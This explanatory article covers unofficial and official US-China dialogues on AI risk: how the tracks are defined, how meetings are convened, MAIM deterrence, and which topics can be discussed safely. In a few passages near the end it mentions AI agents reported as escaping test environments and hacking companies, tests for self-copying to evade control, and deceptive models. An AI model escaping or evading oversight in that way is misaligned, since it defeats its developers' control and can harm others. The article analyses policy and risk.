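# Track 2 and Track 1.5 dialogues on AI risk

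## What the tracks are and how talks on AI have used them

Track 2 dialogues are meetings in which experts from different countries discuss a policy problem without representing their governments. The participants are usually academics, think-tank researchers, scientists, company staff and retired officials. When serving officials join them in a personal capacity, the meeting is a Track 1.5 dialogue. Formal talks between governments are Track 1. During the Cold War, scientists and former officials used unofficial meetings to discuss nuclear weapons, most famously at the Pugwash conferences. American and Chinese experts have used such meetings to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) since about 2019.

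The name comes from a 1981 article in the journal *Foreign Policy* by William Davidson, a psychiatrist, and Joseph Montville, an American diplomat. They contrasted official diplomacy, the first track, with unofficial, unstructured contact between people who assume that goodwill and reasonableness can ease a conflict. Today's dialogues are much more structured, with invited experts and an agenda. Many American writers keep the Roman numeral, "Track II". The Chinese term is 二轨对话, literally "second-track dialogue".

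### Three tests

Three questions settle which track a meeting belongs to.

| | Who attends? | In what capacity? | Can they bind a government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track 1 | Serving officials | As representatives of their governments | Yes, within their instructions |
| Track 1.5 | Outside experts and some serving officials | Everyone in a personal capacity | No |
| Track 2 | Outside experts, including former officials | Everyone in a personal capacity | No |

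The second question matters most when officials attend. The same diplomat can negotiate in a Track 1 meeting one week and attend a Track 1.5 meeting in a different capacity the next. Inviting officials helps an organiser because they can take ideas directly back to their ministries. However, foreign participants may mistake an official's personal remark for a government position, and officials who foresee this tend to say less.

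Nobody in an unofficial meeting can bind a government, so governments can let participants explore ideas that the governments would not put forward themselves. Hass and Edelman (2026), who have both served in the US government, discuss this in *From Geneva*, a podcast episode from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Edelman values Track 2 as a place to look for overlap between two countries' policies while governments keep "total deniability". He adds that officials rarely have time for a hundred hours of discussion on one issue, and that unofficial experts should never claim better access than official negotiators have.

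Edelman also compares Track 2 with the United Nations' group of governmental experts on cybersecurity, in which he took part. The UN runs that process, but governments can adopt or reject its conclusions. An official setting therefore does not prove that a meeting commits anyone, and an organiser should ask the third question separately.

The unofficial tracks have a larger role in AI than they had in nuclear arms control, because private companies, with help from universities, developed the technology and no state has a monopoly on it. Edelman points out that "intergovernmental" talks at the UN generally exclude companies and civil society. Staff of an AI company hold no government post, so they can attend a Track 2 meeting without changing its status. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who wrote about the official talks for the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026, also sees key expertise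 outside policy circles, in AI companies, universities and safety organisations. He would like governments to ask these groups what they know and to move "closer to the margins" of the Track 2 dialogues, which in practice would turn some of those dialogues into Track 1.5.

### Where the line blurs

The tests work best when an expert either works for the government or plainly does not. Many Chinese specialists in AI policy fall in between, because the state owns or supervises the institutions that employ them. One such institution is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), a survey by Concordia AI, which works on AI safety in China, classes CAICT as a government-affiliated think tank. Some former CAICT leaders have become government officials.

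A CAICT researcher at a dialogue holds no ministry post and cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf, so the meeting is Track 2 by all three tests. An American participant would still be wise to assume that the ministry will hear about the conversation. This makes candour harder but helps ideas reach decision-makers, so whether it is a drawback depends on the purpose of the meeting.

State links also make it hard to tell a private opinion from an official signal. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences publicly urged the two governments to revive their official dialogue on AI. Four months later, the Chinese foreign ministry announced that they would. Zhao may have been giving a personal view, or may have known that officials were leaning the same way, and a foreigner listening in January had no way to tell which. Concordia AI's *China-US launch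 AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), which reports Zhao's appeal, notes that Chinese scholars' views are not government policy but help shape the domestic debate.

American participants also have government ties. Hass worked on Xi Jinping's 2015 state visit to the United States while in office, and former officials often keep their contacts and sometimes return to government. But a former official no longer answers to a ministry, while a CAICT researcher's employer does. The label alone therefore gives a funder or a ministry too little information about a meeting. A description that also lists the participants' employers, where the meeting's rules allow it, is more useful.

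### Unofficial dialogues on AI since 2019

Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing began one of the longest-running dialogues, on AI in national security, in about 2019. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* recounts that it continued through the pandemic and a change of US president. Official channels were more fragile in those years. Kimmel recalls that after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended climate talks and several military and law-enforcement dialogues with the United States.

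The number of unofficial dialogues on AI grew in 2023. By May 2024, Concordia AI had counted eight between China and Western countries since 2022. The figure needs some care:

- It combines Track 1.5 and Track 2, so it gives no indication of how many dialogues included serving officials.
- It covers dialogues between China and the West as a whole, not only those with Americans.
- It appears to count series rather than meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together senior scientists from China and the West, had met twice by then, and Concordia AI treats them as one dialogue.
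- Only two of the eight dealt mainly with the safety and governance of "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and narrower systems with dangerous abilities, such as tools for bioengineering.

*The State of AI Safety in China* reports more than 40 unofficial dialogues between the United States and China alone, across all subjects. Even if Americans had taken part in all eight AI dialogues, AI would have been the main subject of fewer than one in five of these US-China dialogues.

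Concordia AI also found that most participants were specialists in foreign policy or the military. There were fewer academic scientists, people from industry and experts in fields such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Such a group is well placed to discuss how an AI-enabled weapon might escalate a crisis, but less able to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities in a new model works. So the dialogues had made little use of the advantage Track 2 has in principle, its freedom to invite the people who build AI.

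In September 2026, Kimmel cited a higher figure, a Concordia AI count of twelve "Track IIs" between China and the West. He gives no starting year and does not say whether the count includes Track 1.5 meetings, dialogues that have since ended, or dialogues on military AI. The number of dialogues may well have risen since 2024, but the two figures are not enough to show that it rose by half.

Much depended on these meetings because the US and Chinese governments held no formal talks on AI risk for two years after May 2024. Experts from the two countries who wanted to discuss the subject with each other had to do so unofficially.

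### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to set up an official dialogue on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department jointly led the American side, which included senior officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania took the lead, rather than the agencies that usually negotiate on the technical governance of AI. The science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator sent people in support.

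These choices reflected different aims. The Americans wanted a specialised channel for managing risks from AI and complained about its misuse, including by China. The Chinese government treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had treated earlier climate talks, and its delegation objected to American export controls on AI chips. Both governments called the talks constructive in the short accounts they published afterwards. The meeting produced no joint statement or project.

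Hass later called the Geneva dialogue "shambolic". He thought the diplomats had not prepared, so the two sides arrived with different expectations about the agenda and what they would achieve. The make-up of the delegations is consistent with his view. Geopolitechs, however, regards a calm discussion between two rivals as a meaningful step in itself. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Concordia AI credits the Geneva dialogue with producing that agreement, although the order of events alone cannot prove it.

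### The official dialogue of 2026

Official talks returned to the agenda when President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks.

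The next step that both sides reported was a meeting in New York on 20 September, where the two governments' teams discussed AI alongside trade (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Bessent proposed that the two governments set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the Chinese government gave no immediate answer and that the talks left out chip export controls.

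The two governments reached an agreement within the week, during Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel between the two countries for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the fact sheet alongside the Chinese version, which keeps the term "AI". The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council "in November 2026".

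Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify for the US-China incident channel and what each side would tell the other. Either side could also fail to answer a call on it. Kimmel recalls that during the spy balloon incident of 2023, the Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call to his counterpart on a crisis phone line. Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, wrote that the dialogue between the two countries must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that Stan (2026) quotes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

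Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of major military operations, a much narrower promise. Either version would go beyond the nuclear statement of 2024.

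It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* reported that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, asked in October for the date of the first meeting, referred the question to the responsible department. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Bessent had said before the Shenzhen summit that the leaders' meeting would advance the dialogue. The US government may therefore regard the summit as the exchange. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as scheduled for that month and mentioned no session. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

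## Setting up a dialogue: purpose, participants and rules

The convenor is the organisation that raises the money, invites the participants and runs the meeting. It should settle the purpose of the dialogue before anything else, because the purpose decides who should attend and what rules they need. A dialogue can aim for:

- A shared scientific judgement. Researchers work out where they agree, for example on whether a safety test is reliable. They need technical knowledge more than contacts in government.
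- Ideas for governments to test. Participants draft a definition, standard or procedure that officials can adopt, change or ignore. At least some of them need to know what officials could accept.
- Fewer misreadings in a crisis. Participants explain how people in their own country would interpret an accident, a threat or a sudden advance in AI. They need to understand how their armed forces and security agencies think.

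The 1975 Asilomar conference is an example of scientists reaching a shared judgement. They wrote safety guidelines for research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and the US National Institutes of Health adopted their recommendations. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) guide for organisers, uses Asilomar as a precedent.

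A dialogue can serve several purposes, but these purposes may conflict. Guest and colleagues suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, because talk of national security encourages each side to see the other's gain as its own loss. A convenor who wants to prevent misreadings in a military crisis cannot follow that advice.

### MAIM and the risk of misreading a rival

Some of the most dangerous misreadings could concern superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that no great power would let a rival reach it alone. A government that feared this would sabotage the rival's project, perhaps by covertly degrading a model's training or, in the extreme case, by attacking data centres. In the resulting standoff, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each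 government holds back because it expects rivals to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

MAIM's name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but MAIM threatens sabotage before a rival's project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack. MAIM therefore depends heavily on what each government believes the other is building. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose setting the threshold for sabotage at AI systems carrying out AI research with full autonomy.

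AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how a government could misjudge a rival's AI progress. American intelligence might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to a breakthrough, when China was only preparing a national cloud computing service. That mistake could lead to sabotage and retaliation. Spies who count chips and data centres could also miss a real breakthrough that comes from a new model design.

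The threshold for a response is hard to define. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that a country could enlarge its training runs so gradually that no single step would prompt one. He adds that a vague threat can still deter. For example, Russia is more careful because it does not know exactly which drone or jet NATO would shoot down.

Delaney also gives rough personal probabilities: 70% that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence, 60% that China would then attack American AI projects, and 60% that the United States would back down. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that such pressures delay AI development by at least six months. A funder who thinks MAIM is unlikely can still see value in preventing a misreading, but MAIM is not an established fact about how governments behave.

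### Could unofficial talks steady the standoff?

Unofficial talks might make such a standoff safer if experts could explain what each side fears and what it would tolerate. In its chapter on MAIM, *Superintelligence Strategy* says states should clarify the escalation ladder, the steps from mild sabotage to open attack. The paper does not argue that unofficial talks would help, and the chapter does not mention them. The "detailed ongoing dialogues" that Hendrycks and Khoja want are between states.

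*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closest to arguing that Track 2 dialogue would stabilise MAIM. The paper includes Track 2 among the ways the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Repeated contact would give foreign governments some evidence about American intentions. It would also help Americans judge whether rivals believed the reassurance or were considering a preventive attack. However, Patell and Guest want to make sabotage less tempting, and they offer no advice on making threats of sabotage clearer. Anyone who presents Track 2 as a stabiliser for MAIM is combining their proposal with the account of the problem in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

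In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr rejects MAIM. He doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and he fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". He would like both governments to promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Participants in a dialogue built on MAIM would discuss which projects might provoke sabotage, while participants in one built on Mazarr's proposal would discuss how to make a promise of restraint believable.

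The obvious objection to both is that unofficial participants cannot make credible promises or threats. Patell and Guest accept much of this. They describe private diplomatic assurances as "cheap talk", because a government that planned to break its word could offer the same assurances. Even a sincere government might change its aims once it had overwhelming power. Assurances from a retired general or a professor are weaker still, because no government backs them.

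Patell and Guest reply that diplomacy should accompany costlier signals. One speculative example is an escrow arrangement, in which the United States would hand over assets and lose them if it broke its commitment. Governments could use diplomatic contacts to negotiate and monitor such an arrangement. Patell and Guest also note that a rival may be unsure what the United States intends, or whether decisive dominance is possible. Such a rival might need only modest reassurance to decide against an attack.

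Track 2 participants still cannot negotiate for their governments, but explaining a government's views takes less authority than making promises for it. A Chinese expert commits no one to anything by telling Americans how colleagues in Beijing would interpret a sudden purchase of chips. The expert might be mistaken, or might exaggerate China's sensitivity to win concessions, so participants should compare such explanations with other evidence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* calls for deterrence to take more account of Chinese perceptions, values and tolerance for risk, and well-chosen participants could help explain these.

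Explaining the stakes too vividly is also risky. Guest and colleagues report that people who hear about large-scale risks from AI sometimes become keener for their own group to build it. A convenor can reduce this danger by asking how each side would interpret particular events and by keeping general talk about winning a race to a minimum.

DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a dialogue series on military AI that met in Thailand in May 2024. In one role play involving two fictional countries, "Green-Land" and "Blue-Land", an algorithm failed and one country's weapon hit a plane, killing the other country's pilot. Nobody had intended the attack, but the participants quickly saw that neither side would believe this in a tense relationship.

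The exercise did not require anyone to promise anything. A former senior US official who took part called it an "eye-opener" for the Chinese participants, who had preferred to discuss broad principles and now saw a reason to discuss how militaries test their weapons. This is an American account of what the Chinese participants learned.

### Choosing between Track 2 and Track 1.5

Serving officials can say whether their ministry would accept an idea, but their presence reduces candour and deniability. Track 2 usually works better for unfinished or politically awkward ideas, and Track 1.5 for drafts that need a reaction from officials. A series can start as Track 2 and invite officials to a later session.

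Convenors can also get some access to officials without putting them in the room. Before the Thailand meeting, the American participants discussed their plans with Pentagon officials who worked on policy and emerging technology, and arranged to report back. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials could brief old colleagues "over a beer". This protects candour, but the officials hear only a summary from people who may be invested in the project, and they cannot question the Chinese participants themselves. The Americans could only hope that their counterparts were briefing Beijing in the same way.

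Participants do not always keep to the labels. The former senior official recalled an argument at an earlier meeting about acceptable error rates. "A Chinese official" had proposed a "75% safety level", and the Americans asked whether he would accept a 25% risk of an accident. He asked in reply what that would cost: "One dead American?" The former official thought the Chinese official might have been joking, but called the exchange "pretty contentious".

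If the man was a serving official, the meeting was Track 1.5, whatever the organisers called it. But the speaker may have used "official" loosely. The man's status mattered to the Americans because the same remark could be a bad joke from an academic or a hint of how a ministry thinks about accidents. A convenor should tell participants beforehand which attendees hold government posts.

### How good is the advice for organisers?

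Guest and colleagues set out most of the remaining choices. They wrote for dialogues about catastrophic accidents with advanced AI, attended mainly by technical experts from American and Chinese institutions. Their advice rests on three sources of evidence:

- Comparable events. They chose the Pugwash conferences, Asilomar and a series of cross-cultural workshops on AI that began in 2019, after a search that they describe as non-systematic. Pugwash involved many Soviet scientists but few Chinese ones. By their count, 139 people attended Asilomar, and only 12 came from institutions in countries not allied to the United States.
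- Handbooks on Track 2, mainly one by Peter Jones and one by Burgess and Burgess. Both are by experienced practitioners, but they deal primarily with violent conflict, particularly between groups within a country.
- Their own knowledge of AI governance. They say that they had limited experience of AI safety dialogues in particular.

None of this measures whether one way of running an AI dialogue works better than another. The advice is still useful as a checklist, and an organiser can depart from a recommendation where the reason for it does not apply. For instance, handbook advice on reconciling communities after violence may matter little to two groups of computer scientists who already read each other's papers. There is less evidence on Track 1.5, which Guest and colleagues leave for future research.

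### Funders and hosts

A dialogue needs funding from a source that neither country associates with a political party or with a hawkish or friendly policy towards the other. Otherwise, officials may avoid it even if the scientists involved produce sound ideas. The Pugwash conferences lost credibility in the United States because they took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, an industrialist whom critics saw as biased towards communism. President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided engaging with them because it feared opponents would accuse it of dealing with communist stooges.

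Turning down partisan money reduces the budget and may mean fewer meetings or a longer search for funds. It also does not guarantee a neutral reputation, since other critics thought Pugwash was too anti-communist.

Organizers can also avoid the appearance of bias by sharing the work between hosts in both countries, as Brookings and Tsinghua do. But each host then has to agree to the agenda and the guest list.

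### Scientists, policy experts and companies

Guest and colleagues favour participants with a technical background. Scientists can often work towards a correct answer together, while political questions tend to divide them by country. Paul Berg, the main organiser of Asilomar, thought technical problems had kept the scientists engaged there. They discussed, for example, how to modify organisms so they could not live outside a laboratory. But an excellent researcher may not know which proposals a government could carry out, or whom to tell about them.

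Foreign policy and military professionals dominate many dialogues on AI, according to both Xu and Sun's *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders* and Concordia AI's survey. Xu and Sun argue that including scientists would make the talks less political and that companies would bring knowledge of how AI systems behave in use. Joint research on a narrow problem, such as deepfakes, could give both groups something practical to do.

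Some meetings have included companies. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere had met experts from Tsinghua University and other Chinese state-backed institutions in Geneva in July and October 2023. Unlike most retired diplomats, company staff can say whether a proposed test would fit into the development of a real model. But they also have commercial interests, and their employers may worry about leaks of sensitive information.

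A company researcher may have little influence over what the company does. If the company later does the opposite of what the researcher supported at the meeting, other participants may feel deceived. Guest and colleagues therefore recommend telling everyone early on how limited each participant's influence may be.

Official talks may eventually include more technical experts and industry representatives. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes including industry representatives in the dialogue's subgroups. If governments take this advice, Track 2 convenors will have less reason to recruit engineers just because official talks lack them, and it will matter more what those engineers can say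 only unofficially.

Whatever their profession, participants should be willing to look beyond official positions and have contacts among the people the dialogue is meant to influence. A convenor should also invite people with different views of the other country, because sceptics at home could easily dismiss the conclusions of a group made up only of enthusiasts for cooperation.

### Third countries and repeat invitations

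Participants from other countries can make a US–China meeting feel less like a contest. They may also protect the American and Chinese participants from accusations of dealing privately with an adversary. However, larger groups find it harder to agree. Many of the leading experts from other countries also live in countries allied to the United States. Guest and colleagues found that, apart from the United States and China, India was the only one of the ten countries publishing the most AI research that was not a clear American ally. A convenor can invite people from neutral countries or countries close to China, but they may have less relevant expertise.

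Including participants from other countries may hinder a small dialogue about a possible military crisis between the United States and China more than it helps. The case for including them is stronger when a dialogue is meant to produce safety guidelines for worldwide use, because people elsewhere may distrust rules written by two great powers.

The convenor of a series must also decide how many people to invite back. Returning participants know the rules and have had time to build trust. Newcomers bring new contacts and sometimes expertise the group lacks, such as biology when the agenda includes biological weapons. A stable core with a few new specialists each time is a reasonable compromise.

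Funders should expect uneven results from either group. In a discussion with Edelman about seven years of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Hass said that some meetings seemed to make no progress before a sudden improvement. A grant that covers only one or two meetings could end during a slow period.

### Venue, interpretation and glossaries

The venue should be comfortable, easy to reach and on neutral ground. Guest and colleagues suggest Singapore or Switzerland, which have fairly good relations with both countries. Both groups would then have to travel and may need visas. Visa problems kept some scientists away from Pugwash, so participants should apply early. Shared meals and excursions help participants get to know each other, so a convenor should leave time for them even though this shortens the formal agenda.

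Many Chinese AI experts speak good English, but inviting only fluent speakers excludes people who may know more about the subject. Using interpreters allows organizers to include them, but it slows the discussion, and the interpreters need to understand machine learning as well as both languages.

Even with good interpretation, participants may still disagree about concepts. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who took part in the military AI dialogue, told DefenseScoop that the two sides had been "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons. The Americans might say "system" where the Chinese said "platform". They understood the difference only after both sides wrote down their definitions.

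"AI safety" causes similar trouble. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a Geopolitechs article by someone who has attended Track 2 meetings, reports that the two sides understood the term very differently. A bilingual glossary with short explanations and examples can bring such differences out before participants draft a proposal. Writing one takes experts' time, and an argument over definitions can fill a whole meeting. But the work can also be a modest form of cooperation, as it seems to have been for American and Chinese specialists in nuclear security. Chinese experts quoted by AI Safety in China have proposed a dialogue on terminology between the two countries.

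### Confidentiality

Under the Chatham House Rule, participants may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it. They can therefore try out ideas their employers might dislike, and a proposal can circulate without a controversial author's name attached. The rule also reduces accountability, because outsiders cannot tell who supported a claim or hold that person to it later.

The rule does not stop participants from reporting to their governments. The former senior US official assumed that someone at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because the Americans wanted their message to reach Beijing. A convenor should therefore advise participants to say only what they are willing for both governments to hear.

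Organizers also have to decide whether to publish the guest list. Keeping it secret may attract people who fear criticism at home for meeting the other side, and it prevents one controversial guest from discrediting everyone else. But outsiders may doubt a meeting whose participants they cannot identify, and any published statement will attract less attention. Asilomar's organizers took the open approach and invited journalists, which Berg believed made the meeting's recommendations more legitimate.

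Guest and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the convenor names the participants who would benefit from publicity, leaves out those who would suffer from it, and says that the list is incomplete. They do not think a convenor could or should hide the participants' identities from governments. Officials who discovered a concealed meeting might suspect an unauthorised attempt to conduct foreign policy.

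### Facilitation

A facilitator chairs the discussion and helps participants understand one another. Guest and colleagues use Jones's distinction between three kinds of contribution: supplying relevant facts or theory, clarifying what somebody has said, and commenting on how the discussion is going.

Jones gives an example of the last. Two groups were deadlocked because each thought its own country's politics were messy and the other's were orderly, so each expected the other to act first. He pointed out that each group saw the other's country the same way, and the deadlock ended.

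During the argument over error rates, a facilitator could have asked what "75%" measured. It might have been the share of tests a weapon passed, the chance of completing a mission without an accident, or a number the speaker had made up. The answer might have given the group something to discuss, though it would not have excused the remark about a dead American.

If participants remain stuck on a subject, the facilitator can pass it to a small working group with the right background. Jones suggests that Indian and Pakistani submariners might make progress where a broader group from the two countries could not, because they share a profession. The other participants may feel less attached to an agreement they did not help write, so the small group should bring back a draft for them to revise.

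An active facilitator can also steer a meeting too much. Participants are more likely to support a proposal they helped shape, and may resent learning that the facilitator favoured a particular proposal from the start. Jones advises facilitators to treat everyone fairly without pretending to have no opinions, and Guest and colleagues add that facilitators should be open about why they took the job.

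## Choosing topics without giving away sensitive information

Participants in a dialogue can give away secrets without meaning to. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), an IAPS brief, recommends topics that American and Chinese experts can discuss with little risk of doing so. Its recommendations are meant to avoid two kinds of leak.

Proliferation is the spread of knowledge about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities, such as writing complex computer code, can serve both civilian and military ends. Proliferation could happen in a meeting if someone explains a safety technique that also makes AI more useful. Guest and Williams give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give the kind of answers that people rate highly. This makes the model safer but also better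 at doing what its owner wants, which could include launching a cyberattack.

Unintended capabilities disclosure means revealing, against a government's wishes, how capable a country's or company's AI is. A participant might do this on purpose to build trust, or by accident while discussing which research companies are investing in. Even if the listeners do not learn how to build anything, a rival government could use the information to target infrastructure that depends on unreliable AI, or act more boldly once it knows what the other side has. Governments sometimes release such information deliberately, for example under an arms control agreement, and Guest and Williams do not count that as a leak.

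Participants can prevent most proliferation by leaving out unpublished technical detail. Disclosure of capabilities is harder to prevent because a single non-technical remark can reveal them.

### Seven themes

Guest and Williams group their topics into seven themes. A topic is usually safer if participants can discuss it using published information than if they draw on their knowledge of unreleased models.

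| Theme | Safer topic | Riskier variant |
|---|---|---|
| Governance by developers | Lessons from letting outsiders audit models before release | How one company audits a model, in enough detail to reveal its design or training data |
| National governance | Whether a country needs one AI regulator or several | Which dangers regulators should tackle first, judging by unreleased models |
| International governance | What it would mean to comply with red lines, such as those scientists agreed in Beijing | Which dangerous capabilities will emerge next, judging by unpublished experiments |
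| Preventing proliferation to other countries | When researchers should hold back a publication | How a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned |
| How AI could cause a catastrophe | What published research on deceptive models implies | A safety problem that a company has seen in an unreleased model |
| Technical safety methods | How to detect that a model is behaving abnormally | How to improve the human feedback used in training |
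| Safety evaluations | How much access auditors need | How to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon |

The last row is riskier because testers often use special prompts or extra training to bring out a dangerous ability, so instructions for the test may help someone acquire that ability. Guest and Williams are more comfortable with sharing tests for "evasive" capabilities, which would help a model escape human control, such as the ability to copy itself to a server that its developer does not control.

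Methods for preventing misuse could also be used for censorship. Chinese rules require generative AI to uphold core socialist values, so a filter that an American designed to block dangerous requests could also help block political speech. Before sharing a method, participants should ask what else it could be used for.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) covers joint research as well as discussion, and adds two dangers. Researchers may have to reveal secrets that are not about AI, such as the weak points of a country's power grid when they estimate what AI-enabled hackers could do to it. Someone could also hide a backdoor in software that the two sides write together.

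Bucknall and colleagues conclude that rivals would find it easier to cooperate on shared protocols and ways to verify claims about AI than on infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, whereas evaluations can involve unpublished techniques for getting the best performance from a model. These techniques can be valuable in themselves. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models.

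### An example: red teaming

Red teaming means attacking a model to find out what harm it could do. A researcher from an American AI company might want to share lessons from this work with Chinese colleagues.

She can safely say that outside red teams should test powerful models before release, since experts strongly supported this in a published 2023 survey. She can also discuss how much access these teams need, how to reward them for finding problems, and how to keep them independent of the company. None of this depends on what her company's models can do.

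Suppose she adds that the company has just started red teaming for the ability to design pathogens. Guest and Williams point out that other participants may take the test as evidence that a model plausibly could do this, even though she has not said that any can. The participants may reason that a company would not pay for the work unless it saw some danger.

How much listeners should infer from hearing about a test depends on how selectively the company tests. In an invented example, a listener might start with a 20% estimate that the model has the ability being tested, and think the company would run the test 90% of the time if the model had the ability and 30% of the time if it did not. Hearing about the test should then raise the estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If the company runs the same tests on every model, the estimate should stay at 20%.

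Red teaming is easier to discuss when developers publish a standard list of tests. A convenor can also ask participants to discuss a fictional model whose abilities are described in the briefing papers, just as the military role play in Thailand used fictional countries.

If the researcher mentions that her company has suddenly tripled its red team, listeners may infer that its newest model is much more dangerous. If she describes the prompts that brought out the ability, she is helping to spread it. Refusing to answer questions about one test can also be revealing if she has talked freely about every other test. It is simpler for participants to agree beforehand not to discuss their employers' current tests.

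Her listeners may also be wrong. The company might have added the test because a customer asked for it, and a Chinese participant could go home with an exaggerated idea of American capabilities. Guest and Williams suggest that a debrief after the meeting might help participants notice such mistakes.

### What the brief leaves out

Guest and Williams consider only leaks from the topics on the agenda. They leave out espionage against participants, which a careful agenda cannot prevent. Some existing rules help with the related question of whom to work with. Bucknall and colleagues note that academics who cooperate with researchers in rival countries may have to check sanctions lists, export controls and the other institution's military links.

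The brief also does not weigh leaks against benefits. Better human feedback in training might prevent accidents in both countries but also make their models more useful for attacks. A funder who worries mainly about accidents will accept more leakage than a defence ministry, so the convenor should agree with both on how much is acceptable before inviting engineers.

It is also unclear whether disclosure makes a race to build AI more dangerous. Guest and Williams cite two formal models with different results. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that more disclosure increases the danger, while Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that it does so only when a small lead greatly improves a developer's chance of winning the race. Both models assume that developers coherently maximise expected utility, which real companies and governments may not do. Disclosure could calm a government that had overestimated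 its rival and alarm one that had underestimated its rival. Guest and Williams therefore think national security is a stronger reason to avoid leaks than the risk of worsening a race.

Some of their assumptions about AI have dated since May 2024:

- **The example of RLHF.** The method was already public in 2024 and is now standard, so explaining it in general terms gives nothing away. Unpublished training methods are the equivalent concern today.
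- **The gap between the two countries.** *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models that anyone can download. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence put the top Chinese models about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, compared with 15% earlier in the year, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Chinese developers now have less to learn from a general American tip, and Americans have more to learn from them. Keeping capable models from third countries is also much harder once anyone can download them.
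- **Evasion.** Guest and Williams found the real examples of AI seeking power unconvincing, and thought a rival could hardly use an AI's ability to evade oversight as a weapon. By September 2026, as Kimmel notes, AI agents had escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. Detailed methods for testing whether a model can escape now need much the same care as tests of hacking ability.
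- **The law.** Guest and Williams took their definition of a dual-use foundation model from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Newer rules can change quickly. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, and by mid-July it had lifted the controls on one of them, MacCarthy and Schonander report. Company staff may need legal advice before they discuss such models abroad.

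### Which topics do both sides want?

*Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025) looked for common ground in more than 40 US and Chinese documents, including government policies and companies' own governance documents. The researchers read them in the original languages and compared the risks they covered and the ways of governing AI they favoured, using categories adapted from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

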